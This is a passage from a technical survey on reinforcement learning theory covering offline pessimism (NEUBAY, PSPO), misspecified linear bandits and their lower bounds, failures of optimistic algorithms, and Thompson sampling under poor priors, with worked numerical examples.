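A conservative method has the higher average on all four. NEUBAY had the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, with statistically significant gains on 3. Its results by dataset quality and coverage partly support the bandit argument. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of the 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

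Whole systems differ in many design choices besides pessimism, so Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. On the 12 D4RL walking datasets, the average score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with a moderate one and 57.4 with the strongest. They had tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty, which somewhat favors that version.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. On data logged from a moderately good one-legged hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, close to the best conservative result of 110.8. In AntMaze, where a conservative method led by a wide margin, adding a penalty to NEUBAY made it much worse. A lack of pessimism therefore can't fully explain NEUBAY's weakness there, which Ni and colleagues attribute to inaccurate models and sparse rewards. They suggest putting the penalty back when safety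 is critical.

### Posterior sampling with a tie to the log

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports better averages with a different design, PSPO, which trains ten models and samples from them to generate imagined data. The probability of drawing a model falls exponentially with the squared mismatch between the agent's current value estimates and the values the model implies. Ordinary Bayesian updating would instead weight the models by how well they predict the recorded transitions.

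PSPO averaged 91.2 on 18 D4RL datasets. The best of its seven rivals, the method described earlier that uses the k-th lowest of several models' predictions, averaged 88.2. PSPO came first on 13 datasets, and conservative methods won on the other five, which were all three logs of random behaviour and two of the three logs of expert behaviour. The losses on random data are evidence against the idea that dropping pessimism helps most when the log is poor, although PSPO's policy has no memory and so can't adapt as NEUBAY's does.

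PSPO's lead is also less certain than it looks. Lin and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 against the best rival, but their test statistic of 2.019 over 18 datasets gives that value only in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.06. Their comparison also leaves out VIPO, a conservative method for which Ni and colleagues collected results. On the 12 datasets that both papers use, PSPO averages 84.0 and VIPO averages 83.6.

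Lin and colleagues call PSPO "pessimism-free" because it subtracts no penalty for uncertainty, and its models did predict higher returns than the policy achieved. But PSPO penalises the policy for departing from the one that collected the data, which Buckman and colleagues classify as a form of pessimism. Removing that penalty lowered the score on every dataset, by 5 to 79 percent. The experiments therefore show that an agent can do without an uncertainty penalty while it keeps a penalty for departing from the data-collecting policy.

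Lin and colleagues also tested PSPO on a simulated task in which the agent has to sell a currency holding before a deadline. In the log used for training, 80 percent of the actions were to wait. PSPO earned more than both the conservative and the model-free methods it was compared with. A policy that stays close to such a log will mostly wait, so weaker pessimism could be expected to help here.

### Choosing the degree of caution from the log alone

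All these methods have settings to tune. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by running the trained policies in the true environment, which they describe as common practice for rival methods too. Someone with only a fixed dataset can't do this. Both penalties and Bayesian methods might work well with such tuning but badly without it, so we can't tell from the published scores which approach is safer when a fixed dataset is all we have.

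In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) try to remove this step. Their Bayesian agent uses the spread of its models' predictions to estimate how well a policy will perform, and chooses its settings using that estimate and a measure of the uncertainty that remains given the data. They prove that, under standard regularity conditions, its regret shrinks like 1/√N with N recorded transitions, the best possible worst-case rate. In their experiments, the average error of the performance estimates was less than a quarter of that of an established method. They also apply the tuning procedure to conservative algorithms, and concede that these can beat their Bayesian agent on standard benchmarks, where the logs contain little variety.

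## How much does a slightly wrong linear model cost any learner?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the model class contains the true model. When it doesn't, part of the loss is the same whether the learner is optimistic, pessimistic or greedy. Suppose a linear model with d features predicts every action's mean reward to within ε. With some features, finding an action within about ε of the best one takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with d. If the learner accepts an error of order ε√d, a few thousand queries can be enough.

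Lattimore and colleagues first remove the noise to isolate the effect of the wrong model. The learner knows d features for each of k actions. In each query, it picks an action and sees that action's exact mean reward. At the end, it must name an action whose mean reward is less than δ below the best. Here δ is a target error, not a failure probability.

### One good action among nearly orthogonal features

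Suppose one of k actions gives a positive reward and the others give nothing. Without further information, the learner can only try the actions one by one, which takes (k + 1)/2 queries on average. Features help only if they provide some information about which action gives the reward.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, showed how to build features that give no hint at all. Only d vectors in d dimensions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but a far larger number can be nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, two random vectors of length one typically have an inner product of only about 0.03. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, there is room for about

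k = exp((d − 1)η²/8)

vectors of length one whose inner products with each other all lie between −η and η.

Use these vectors as the features of the k actions, with η = ε/δ. Let the good action a* have reward δ, and set the weights to θ = δa*. The linear model then predicts

⟨a*, θ⟩ = δ, and |⟨a, θ⟩| ≤ δη = ε for every other action a.

The true rewards are δ and 0, so the model is right to within ε everywhere. The same features would work whichever action was the good one, so they don't help the learner find it. Lattimore and colleagues conclude that for any δ above ε, there are features with which every learner needs at least

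½ exp((d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)²)

queries on average in the worst case. With 1,000 features and ε = 0.001, this gives the following numbers.

| Target error δ | Queries that some features make necessary |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 18 trillion (1.8 × 10¹³) |
| 0.003 | 530,000 |
| 0.004 | 1,200 |
| 0.005 | 74 |

The first row needs about 36 trillion actions. With a million actions, a learner could try them all, and the construction could hide a reward of only about 0.003. So the result matters most when the set of actions is very large, as when each action is a sentence or a long sequence of moves.

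Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, compare the problem to finding a needle in a haystack. They point out that anyone could generate these features without knowing anything about the rewards. With a million actions and a hidden reward of 1, about 11,000 such features are enough to reduce ε to 0.1. A small ε is therefore weak evidence that the features are useful if there are very many of them, but a few features can achieve a small ε only if they contain information about the rewards.

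### Querying a well-spread set of actions

The positive result uses least squares, but the learner chooses carefully where to collect its data. Let ρ(a) be the share of weight that it gives to action a, and let

G = Σ ρ(a) a aᵀ.

G is the matrix V from the analysis of optimism, without the identity matrix and divided by the number of observations. As before, bᵀG⁻¹b is large when action b points in a direction with little data. The average of aᵀG⁻¹a over the chosen actions is d, so its maximum over all actions is at least d. In 1960 Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that some choice of ρ brings the maximum down to d. The actions it uses lie on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid centred at zero that contains every feature vector.

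This ideal design may need as many as d(d + 1)/2 actions, or about 500,000 for 1,000 features. A design that allows a maximum of 2d instead needs at most

4d log log d + 16

actions, which is about 7,750. The learner queries each of them once, fits the weights by least squares, and picks the action with the highest prediction.

To see where √d comes in, write Δ̃_a for the deviation of action a from the best linear model, as before. The deviations at the queried actions shift the learner's prediction for another action b by

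Σ ρ(a) Δ̃_a c_a, with c_a = bᵀG⁻¹a,

where c_a measures how strongly the observation at a affects the prediction at b. Then:

1. The shift is at most ε Σ ρ(a)|c_a|, because no deviation is larger than ε.
2. Σ ρ(a)|c_a| ≤ √(Σ ρ(a)c_a²), because an average size is never larger than the root of the average square.
3. Σ ρ(a)c_a² = bᵀG⁻¹b, by the definition of G.
4. bᵀG⁻¹b ≤ 2d, by the choice of design.

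The shift is therefore at most ε√(2d). In the worst case, each deviation has the same sign as its c_a, so they all push the prediction the same way. Random noise would partly cancel out, and the learner could average it away by repeating its queries. Repetition doesn't reduce the deviations, because the deviation at an action is the same every time.

Action b's own deviation adds at most another ε. The learner may overestimate the action it picks and underestimate the best one, so its choice is worse than the best by at most

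2ε(1 + √(2d)).

With 1,000 features and ε = 0.001, this is about 0.091. A learner therefore needs at most 7,750 queries to guarantee an error of about 0.09, but may need more than 10¹³ to reach an error of 0.002. These bounds don't determine how many queries it needs for an error between about 0.005 and 0.09.

In the earlier dial example, straight lines approximate x² with ε = 0.125. The ideal design queries only x = 0 and x = 1, so the fitted line is x. Its error is at most 0.25, within the bound of 0.30. With evenly spread data, the learner undervalued x = 1. It now correctly picks x = 1, partly because it tried that point directly.

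Extra features can also do harm because of the factor √d. Going from 100 to 1,000 features improves the guarantee only if ε falls by more than a factor of about 3.2. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, note that a more complex model can perform worse even with unlimited data, so this is a different problem from overfitting.

### The cost per round in a bandit

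With noisy rewards, Lattimore and colleagues use the same design in phases. In each phase the learner plays a well-spread set of the remaining arms, fits the weights, and drops the arms whose predictions are clearly below the highest. It then doubles the length of the next phase. Over T rounds its regret is at most a constant times

√(dT log(kT)) + εT√d log T.

The first term comes from noise, and its average per round shrinks towards zero, while the second term's average never does. A learner that knows ε can avoid the log T factor in the second term by using a more lenient rule for dropping arms.

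No learner can avoid a lasting loss of this kind while it has tried only a small share of the arms. Take a million arms, 1,000 features and ε = 0.001 again, with a hidden reward of 0.003. After 100,000 rounds, a learner has tried at most a tenth of the arms, so it has probably not found the good one, and its average loss is still close to 0.003 per round. The upper bound is about 0.03, before constants and logarithms. It is larger mostly by a factor of √(8 log k), about 10 here.

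A learner that instead ignores the features and treats every arm separately has average regret √(k/T), leaving out constants and logarithms. This falls below ε√d only after k/(dε²) rounds, which is a billion in this example. Until then, the slightly wrong model gives the better guarantee.

### Why prediction alone is cheaper

The factor √d doesn't appear in supervised learning, where the average squared error of least squares is of order d/n + ε². In the hidden-reward example with δ = 0.002, a learner that predicted zero for every action would have an average squared error of about 10⁻¹⁹, but its predictions wouldn't show which action to take.

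A learner that picks its own actions needs accurate values for those actions, which may be rare in its data. As in the offline analysis, let C be the largest ratio of an action's frequency in use to its frequency in the data. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) prove in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* that least squares can have a squared error of almost Cε² in use, even with unlimited data.

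For example, let ε = 0.01 and C = 100. One candidate function is wrong by 0.01 everywhere. Another is wrong by 0.1 on 1 percent of the data and right on the rest. Both have an average squared error of 0.0001, so a tiny change is enough to make least squares prefer the second. If the learner then acts only where that function is wrong, its error is ten times larger than it would have been with the first.

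Amortila and colleagues avoid this by comparing each pair of candidate functions only where their predictions differ by at least about 3ε. The second function's slightly better accuracy on the other 99 percent of the data then doesn't count. With enough data, the squared error in use is of order ε² regardless of C, but the amount of data needed still grows in proportion to C. If the data cover k actions evenly and the learner then plays just one of them, C equals k, so the method doesn't find the hidden action any faster than trying the actions one by one.

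### Exponential costs over several steps

Du and colleagues' main results concern Markov decision processes, where a small set of actions can still produce a very large number of routes. In their example, a binary tree, the agent chooses between two branches at each level, and one state at the bottom gives a reward of 1. The agent knows the whole tree but not which state has the reward. An optimistic agent can plan a route to an unfamiliar state, but here every bottom state is equally unfamiliar.

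With nearly perpendicular features for the states, a linear function approximates the values of every policy to within ε. Any algorithm that finds a policy within 1/2 of the best with probability 0.9 then needs a number of episodes of order

min(number of states, 2^H, exp(dε²/16)).

The number of episodes the agent needs grows exponentially with the horizon H once the linear model's error ε is at least of order √(H/d), where d is the number of features. For example, with 20 choices in a row and about 12,000 features, the agent still needs on the order of a million episodes even though ε is only 0.1.

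Du and colleagues argue that the example is not unusual, because random features would produce it almost every time and modern neural networks have very many features. Van Roy and Dong's objection applies here too, since features from a network trained on a related task are not random. How far the lower bound applies to such a network depends on how much information its features give about the rewards, which ε doesn't measure.

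Even a perfect linear representation may not make learning efficient. Du and colleagues prove a similar exponential lower bound when a linear rule describes the best policy exactly, with a clear margin between the best action and the alternative. If the agent could watch an expert follow that policy, it could learn by simple imitation from a polynomial number of examples. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that the agent may need exponentially many queries even when it has a simulator and the best policy's values are exactly linear. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) shows that a simulator can nevertheless exponentially reduce the number of samples needed for learning.

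Lattimore and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming both a simulator and features that approximate the values of all policies to within ε. Their agent simulates its current policy from a well-spread set of states and actions, extends the results to all other states by least squares, and switches to the greedy policy for those values. It repeats this until the policy is nearly as good as the features allow. With rewards discounted by γ per step, the final error is of order

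ε√d/(1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the error bound ε√d/(1 − γ)² is about 316, before constants. With rewards of at most 1 per step, no policy's value can exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (2022) improves the factor 1/(1 − γ)² to 1/(1 − γ), up to logarithms. This lowers the bound to about 3, but the factor √d remains.

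### Features with more structure

The factor √d is a worst case, and the factor is much smaller for some features. Maran and Szepesvari show in *Beyond Least Squares* that the Lebesgue constant governs how much least squares amplifies the error. This constant is the largest factor by which the fit can magnify a deviation's highest value, and it depends on the features and the data distribution. For straight lines and evenly spread data on the dial, it is 5/3, while the four-step argument above gives a factor of 2.

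Their 2026 paper applies this to kernel methods, which assume that similar actions have similar rewards. For some kernels with a single input, the amplification grows only logarithmically as the model becomes more flexible. With m inputs, the bound raises the logarithm to the power 2m − 1. If the logarithm is 7 and there are three inputs, this factor is about 17,000, so with several inputs the improvement may appear only in extremely flexible models. When the learner chooses its own actions, Maran and Szepesvári have it fit a separate model in each region of the action space, so that an error in one region can't distort predictions in another. For a common class of kernels, the misspecification then adds only about εT to the regret, but the learner has to know ε.

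Sparsity offers another way out. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, assume that only s of the d features matter, though the learner doesn't know which. Their first algorithm lists every set of s features together with a fine grid of possible weights. It then looks for an action on which two candidates clearly disagree, queries it, and eliminates at least one of them. This gives an error of order ε, with no factor of √d, after about

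(1/ε)^s · (number of ways to choose s features from d)

queries. With 1,000 features, ε = 0.001 and s = 2, that is about 500 billion.

A less demanding version fits the weights of each set of features by least squares on a well-spread design, but its error is of order ε√s. For s = 2, about two million queries guarantee an action within 0.018 of the best. This gap is about a fifth of the 0.091 the learner can guarantee without sparsity, but achieving it takes over 250 times as many queries. For s = 5, there are 8 trillion sets of features to check.

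Dong and Yang prove that any learner needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with s to get an error much smaller than sε. An error of order sε takes only a number of queries polynomial in s and 1/ε. That error improves on ε√d only when s is below about √d, so with 1,000 features, the improvement requires that no more than about 30 of them matter.

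## What goes wrong with optimistic algorithms when the model class is wrong?

When the model class is wrong, data on other actions can pull the best action's upper value below its true value. An optimistic algorithm may then never correct its mistake.

### How one odd arm misleads an optimist

Suppose a drug comes in three doses, and the agent assumes that the mean reward changes linearly with the dose.

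| Dose | True mean | Line through the low and high doses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The medium dose deviates from the pattern by 0.4. A line with the same size of error at every dose is off by 0.2 at each, so ε = 0.2.

An optimistic agent never tries the medium dose. On any straight line, the medium dose's value is the average of the other two, so its upper value can't be above both of theirs. The agent tries the low dose until its upper value falls to about 0.8. The low dose's interval then extends 0.6 on either side of its estimate. The medium dose's interval extends half as far, from 0.2 to 0.8, and excludes its true value of 0.9. The agent settles on the high dose and loses 0.1 in every round from then on.

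Trying the best action at first doesn't always help. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* proves that an optimistic algorithm can fail with only two arms and one feature. Suppose an agent chooses between a machine of size 1 and a machine of size 2, and assumes that reward is proportional to size. The mean reward per round is −0.4 for the small machine and −0.3 for the large one. If the factor R in the confidence width is 4 and there is no noise, the agent runs the large machine for about 180 rounds, until it is sure that reward falls with size. It then switches to the small machine permanently. The large machine has the higher average in its data, but every model in its class that predicts negative rewards ranks the small machine first.

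### Why fast linear algorithms share this weakness

In the same paper, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan prove a result about any algorithm, optimistic or not, whose regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, on every linear problem. For each such algorithm, there is a problem in which a single arm deviates from the linear pattern and the algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T.

The proof relies on an arm that the algorithm rarely tries. Suppose a linear problem has d = 2 features, 1,000 arms and T = 1,000,000 rounds, and every inferior arm is at least 0.5 worse than the best. If the regret is about d√T, or 2,000, the algorithm pulls inferior arms at most about 4,000 times. Some inferior arm therefore gets only about four pulls on average.

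Raising that arm's mean until it is the best by 0.25 changes the algorithm's data only when it pulls the arm, and a few noisy rewards often won't reveal the difference. If they don't, the algorithm continues as before, and its regret is about 250,000 over the million rounds. An upper confidence bound rule that ignored the features would have regret of order √(kT), or about 32,000. A linear algorithm learns quickly because it rules out arms it has barely tried, which is also why it can miss a good arm that doesn't fit the linear model.

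### A wider bonus when ε is known

An agent that knows ε can widen its intervals to allow for the deviations. Its least-squares prediction for an action a is a weighted sum of past rewards, in which the reward from round s has weight aᵀV⁻¹a_s. Each of those rewards may be off the linear pattern by up to ε, so together the deviations can shift the prediction by at most

ε Σ |aᵀV⁻¹a_s|, summed over past rounds s.

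Lattimore and colleagues add this amount to the usual bonus, R·u(a). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the extra bonus is at most ε√t·u(a) after t rounds. For actions that the agent plays regularly, the unfamiliarity u(a) shrinks roughly like √(d/t), so the extra bonus levels off at about ε√d instead of shrinking to zero. The regret is of order

d√T log T + εT√(d log T).

Without the extra bonus, the loss can be much larger than ε√d. Lattimore and colleagues show this in a contextual bandit, where the available actions change from round to round. The true weights are (1/2, −1/2). Let ε = 0.1. For the first 300,000 rounds, the agent has only one action in each round. Its features are (0.1, 0) in odd rounds and (0, 0.1) in even ones. The linear part of the reward is 0.05 in odd rounds and −0.05 in even ones, but deviations of size 0.1 turn these into −0.05 and 0.05. Least squares therefore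 estimates the weights as (−1/2, 1/2), with both signs wrong.

The agent then chooses between an action with features (2, 1), worth 1/2, and doing nothing, worth 0. It predicts −0.50 for the action, with a width of about 0.47, so the upper value is just below zero and the agent does nothing. Doing nothing gives it no new information, so it repeats this choice and loses 1/2 relative to the better action in every later round. A smaller ε lengthens the misleading period but doesn't prevent the failure. With the extra bonus, the upper value of the better action rises by about 3 and the agent plays it.

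As the hidden-reward problem showed, a loss close to ε√d can be unavoidable when there are very many arms. The loss of 1/2 is avoidable, and occurs because the algorithm uses an interval that accounts only for noise to decide when to stop exploring. Forcing it to try the better action about 300 times would have been enough to correct that action's predicted value.

The wider bonus limits the loss, but it doesn't always lead the agent to the best action. In the dose example, the bonus adds the same 0.2 to all three upper values, so the agent still never tries the medium dose. The agent loses 0.1 per round, which is well within the guarantee.

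Computing the exact bonus for an action takes one step per past round. Takemori and Sato (2020), in *Approximation Theory Based Methods for RKHS Bandits*, replace the exact bonus with a running total that takes about d² steps per action, where d is the number of features, but this raises the lasting loss from order ε√d to order εd. With 20 features and a million past rounds, each action takes about 400 steps instead of a million, and the factor multiplying ε rises from about 4.5 to 20.

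In their setting, the agent can know ε. They approximate a smooth reward function with a limited number of simpler functions and choose how many to use. If the reward function is as smooth as they assume, that number determines the error. In simulations with about 1,000 actions and 5,000 rounds, their method had almost the same regret as a standard kernel method but took less than a minute, while the kernel method took about an hour and a half.

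### Elimination with designed sampling

The phased elimination algorithm from the previous section doesn't need ε as an input. In each phase it samples a well-spread set of the remaining arms, whether or not they look promising, which limits the bias in every prediction to about 2ε√d.

In the dose example, elimination finds the best arm. The agent starts by sampling the low and high doses and predicts 0.5 for the medium one. The low dose trails the high dose by 0.6, while the medium dose is predicted to trail it by only 0.3, so the agent drops the low dose first. With two doses left, it has to sample both. It fits a line to the new data alone, finds values of 0.9 for the medium dose and 0.8 for the high dose, and drops the high dose. If the medium dose had been close to the low one, the agent would probably have dropped both in the same phase.

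The general guarantee is therefore no better than the one for the wider bonus. A phase can eliminate the best remaining arm, but some arm within 2ε(1 + 2√d) of it will survive, which is about 20ε with 20 features. These losses can add up over the phases, which is why the regret bound has an extra factor of log T.

Elimination also needs a fixed list of actions. For contextual problems, *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) proposes another method that doesn't use optimism. In each round, the agent sets its action probabilities by weighing predicted reward against how well the resulting data would cover the alternatives. Qin and Zhang extend the method to misspecified models and point out that, with general model classes, optimistic algorithms can have regret proportional to T even when the class contains the truth.

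### When ε is unknown

Optimistic methods can adapt to an unknown ε if they are selective about their data. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) analyses an older algorithm of this kind, SupLinUCB. It keeps a separate dataset for each of several precision levels and starts every round at the coarsest level. If some action is too unfamiliar at that level, the agent plays it and adds the result to that level's dataset. Otherwise, it drops the actions that look clearly worse and moves to the next level. Each dataset stays fairly small, which limits the bias that can build up. Takemura and colleagues proved in 2021 that the lasting loss is again of order ε√d.

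| Method | Needs to know ε | Lasting loss per round | Allows changing actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism, usual bonus | No | Up to 1/2 in the example, even for tiny ε | Yes |
| Optimism, exact extra bonus | Yes | ε√d | Yes |
| Optimism, cheaper extra bonus | Yes | εd | Yes |
| Phased elimination | No | ε√d | No |
| SupLinUCB | No | ε√d | Yes |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

Another approach is to test the model before relying on it. With d features, the algorithm in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* samples d + 1 arms and uses d of them to predict the reward of the last. If the prediction error is small, it runs the linear optimistic algorithm. Otherwise it ignores the features and treats every arm separately, which keeps its regret at order √(kT) for k arms and T rounds. The test works when most arms deviate from the linear pattern, but it easily misses a single deviating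 arm. With 1,000 arms and 20 features, the 21 sampled arms include that arm only about 2 percent of the time.

An adaptive agent's loss depends on ε, but the agent doesn't learn ε's value, so it can't tell whether its lasting loss is 0.001 or 0.3. This matters when it has to certify its answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) study an agent that must name every nearly best option with high confidence, for instance to select drug candidates, in *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits*. They argue that if the agent knows its model is wrong but has no upper bound on the error, the features don't help it.

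In the dose example, suppose the agent knows the values of the low and high doses and that some line is within L of all three values. The medium dose's value must then be within 2L of 0.5. If L is 0.01, that value is at most 0.52, and the agent can rule out the medium dose without trying it. If L is above 0.15, the medium dose could be the best, so the agent has to try it. Li and colleagues prove that once the allowed error passes a certain level, the lower bound on the number of samples is the same as without features. That level is at most the difference between the highest and lowest means.

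### Errors that pass through value updates

In a Markov decision process, an approximation error at one step also distorts what the agent fits at the step before.

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) analyses optimistic value iteration when the rewards and transition probabilities are within ε of a linear form. As in the bandit, the agent needs an allowance for bias that grows with the square root of the number of past episodes. The regret over T steps is then of order

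√(d³H³T) + εdHT,

up to logarithmic factors. With 20 features, ten-step episodes and ε = 0.001, the second term is about 2 per episode out of a possible 10, before constants.

Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) use a weaker condition in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*. The inherent Bellman error I is the largest error that can remain when the closest linear function approximates the exact Bellman update of a linear next-step value function. It is zero if the class is Bellman complete.

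Like the penalties in PEVI, a separate bonus for every state can produce value functions outside the class, and the inherent Bellman error I doesn't measure how well the agent can fit their updates. Each least-squares fit may then magnify the error it inherits by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, the error could grow by a factor of about 3 million over ten steps.

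Zanette and colleagues avoid this by choosing the weights for all steps together. Their algorithm, ELEANOR, searches the confidence ellipsoids around the least-squares estimates for the combination that gives the initial state the highest value. The agent is still optimistic, but every value function stays linear. Over K episodes the regret is of order

Hd√K + H√d·I·K,

up to logarithmic factors. If values lie between −1 and 1 and I = 0.001, the lasting loss in a problem of the same size is about 0.045 per episode. Zanette and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case every learner has a loss of this order, optimistic or not. They leave open whether a computer can carry out the search efficiently.

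### When a wrong model does no harm

The lasting loss can disappear if ε is small compared with the smallest gap Δ between the best action and any inferior one. Zhang and colleagues' agent adds a reward to its regression only when the played action's unfamiliarity exceeds a threshold of order Δ/√d. By the same argument as in the elliptical potential lemma, this can happen only a limited number of times, so the allowance for bias stops growing. In all other rounds, the interval is narrow enough to keep the loss below Δ. Since every inferior action loses at least Δ, the agent must have picked the best action in those rounds.

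With high probability, the total regret is then of order d²/Δ, however many rounds follow. This requires ε to be below order Δ/√d, and Zhang and colleagues prove that efficient learning is impossible in general above that order. With 20 features and Δ = 0.1, Δ/√d is about 0.02, but the theorem's constants require ε to be below about 0.00003 for noise of standard deviation 1 and a 5 percent chance of failure. Their agent also has to know Δ, although SupLinUCB achieves the same rate without knowing it.

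Large model errors are harmless if they affect only bad actions. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (Liu, Yin and Wang, 2023) assumes that the error at each action is at most a fixed fraction of that action's gap, which is how far its expected reward falls below the best action's. If the fraction is 0.3, the model can be off by up to 0.15 at an action with a gap of 0.5, but it must be exactly right at the best action, where the gap is zero. When the fraction is small enough, the usual optimistic algorithm has regret of order √T without a wider bonus. The proof shows that the regret caused by misspecification is at most a fraction of the total regret, then subtracts that fraction from both sides of the inequality. The assumption is difficult in practice because the model has to be most accurate at an action that the agent hasn't yet identified.

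A model can be badly wrong about the best action's value and still rank that action first. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example with one feature, which is 3 for arm 1 and 1 for arm 2. The true means are 20 and 18. Even the best linear fit is wrong by 8.5, more than four times the gap of 2 between the arms. Fitting only arm 1's data gives a weight of about 6.7, fitting only arm 2's gives 18, and fitting any mixture gives a weight in between. Every positive weight ranks arm 1 first, so the agent chooses correctly whatever data it has collected.

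The same test works with d features. Any d arms with linearly independent features determine a set of weights that fits their true means exactly. If all such sets of weights rank the best arm first, so does every least-squares fit to noise-free data, however often the agent has played each arm. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that the usual optimistic algorithm then has regret of order √T. They prove the same for a mostly greedy agent that explores at random with probability 1/√t in round t, so the result doesn't depend on optimism. They also extend the idea to value functions in Markov decision processes and suggest that it helps explain why deep reinforcement learning often works with inaccurate values.

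Nobody can run this test in advance, because it requires the true means. The examples above in which optimism fails also fail the test. In the machine example, both machines' data imply a negative weight, which always ranks the worse machine first. In the dose example, no straight line ranks the medium dose above both others.

### Optimism with a penalty for leaving a reference policy

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study an objective common in language-model training. The agent maximises

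expected reward − KL(π, π_ref)/η,

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far its policy π departs from a reference policy π_ref. A larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(η × reward) and rescales the results to add up to one. Hong and colleagues' agent adds a bonus that includes ε to its reward estimates and samples from the corresponding policy. If ε is unknown, they suggest running a copy of the algorithm for each of several candidate values and choosing among the copies.

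A misspecification error of ε reportedly adds regret of order ηTε² in bandits and ηH³Tε² over T episodes of H steps. With ε = 0.01 and η = 1, the bandit term is 0.0001 per round. The error is squared because the best policy changes smoothly with the rewards, and a small mistake near the maximum of a smooth objective has only a second-order effect.

The benchmark is also easier to match than in an ordinary bandit, because it is the best regularised policy instead of the best action. Unless η is very large, the best regularised policy hardly ever plays a single action that is slightly better than a million others, so an agent that never finds that action loses almost nothing by this measure.

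However, the bandit theorem as stated has a gap, because its conditions make the bonus for an untried action shrink towards ε as the planned number of rounds T grows. If such an action is worth 1 and the agent initially estimates its value as 0, its upper value is far too low, as in the dose example. A bonus large enough to cover this case would multiply the ε² term by a measure of the model class's complexity. For linear features that measure is roughly d, so the loss per round would be of order η(ε√d)².

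## What do Thompson sampling and other Bayesian learners come to believe when their prior or model is wrong?

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each model it considers, and updates this prior to a posterior by Bayes' rule as data arrive. In Thompson sampling, the agent explores by drawing one model from the posterior in each round and taking the action that would be best if that model were true.

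A prior that gives the true model too little weight can mislead a Bayesian agent, but data can correct this if the agent collects the data it needs. If the agent's set of models leaves out the true one, the posterior cannot converge to it, however much data the agent collects.

### A randomised relative of optimism

Because the agent acts on a random draw, it plays each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being best. In the opening example, arm A had averaged 0.60 over 100 trials and arm B 0.55 over 4. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the two means are bell curves centered on these averages, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.25. It then picks B about 42 percent of the time, whereas at this point a greedy agent would always pick A and an optimist would always pick B.

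*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of Thompson sampling that is closer to optimism. The agent draws k models instead of one and picks the arm with the highest value in any of them. With ten draws, it picks B about 97 percent of the time. Drawing more models samples further into the upper tail of each belief, much as a larger bonus does. Ordinary Thompson sampling is close enough to optimism to share its weakness in the three-arm problem, where the most informative arm was one the agent already knew to be bad.

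### A prior that gives the truth too little weight

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analyze how much a bad prior hurts performance in the smallest interesting case, with two arms and two models, one of them true. In their hard example, arm 2 has a mean reward of 1/2 under both models. Arm 1 has a mean reward of 1/2 + Δ under the true model and 1/2 − Δ under the false one, so the learner can tell the models apart only by pulling arm 1.

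If the true model has prior probability p, the agent pulls arm 1 in only about a fraction p of the early rounds. It needs on the order of 1/Δ² pulls to learn which model is right, which takes about 1/(pΔ²) rounds, and it loses Δ in nearly all of them. The total is about 1/(pΔ), unless the T rounds run out first. The worst gap is the one the agent can only just detect by the end, about 1/√(pT), and the regret is then of order

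√(T/p).

When the prior favours the truth, the regret is at most of order √((1 − p)T). Liu and Li prove that Thompson sampling cannot improve on either rate in the worst case. The upper bounds assume that no single reward changes the odds between the models by more than a fixed factor. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, these rates give a regret of 10,000 if the true model starts with a probability of 1 percent and 100 if it starts with 99 percent.

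The proof uses the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the expected value of 1/(the true model's posterior probability) never changes if the true model is in the set. This means the true model's probability has at most a one in ten chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value. An agent with a poor prior may still take a very long time to identify the true model, but what it observes will rarely lead it to reject that model. This guarantee does not apply when the true model is outside the set.

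A bad enough prior can prevent any learning in the time available. Suppose a safe arm always pays 0.5, and each of ten risky arms either always pays 1 or always pays 0. The agent has T = 1,000 rounds, and its prior gives each risky arm a 1/T² chance, or one in a million, of paying 1. Exactly one of them pays 1. The agent tries that arm with a probability of one in a million per round, or about one in a thousand over all the rounds. It therefore almost certainly earns 0.5 less per round than it would by always playing the good arm, or about 500 less in total. Trying each risky arm once would have reduced its earnings by at most 9 relative to the same baseline.

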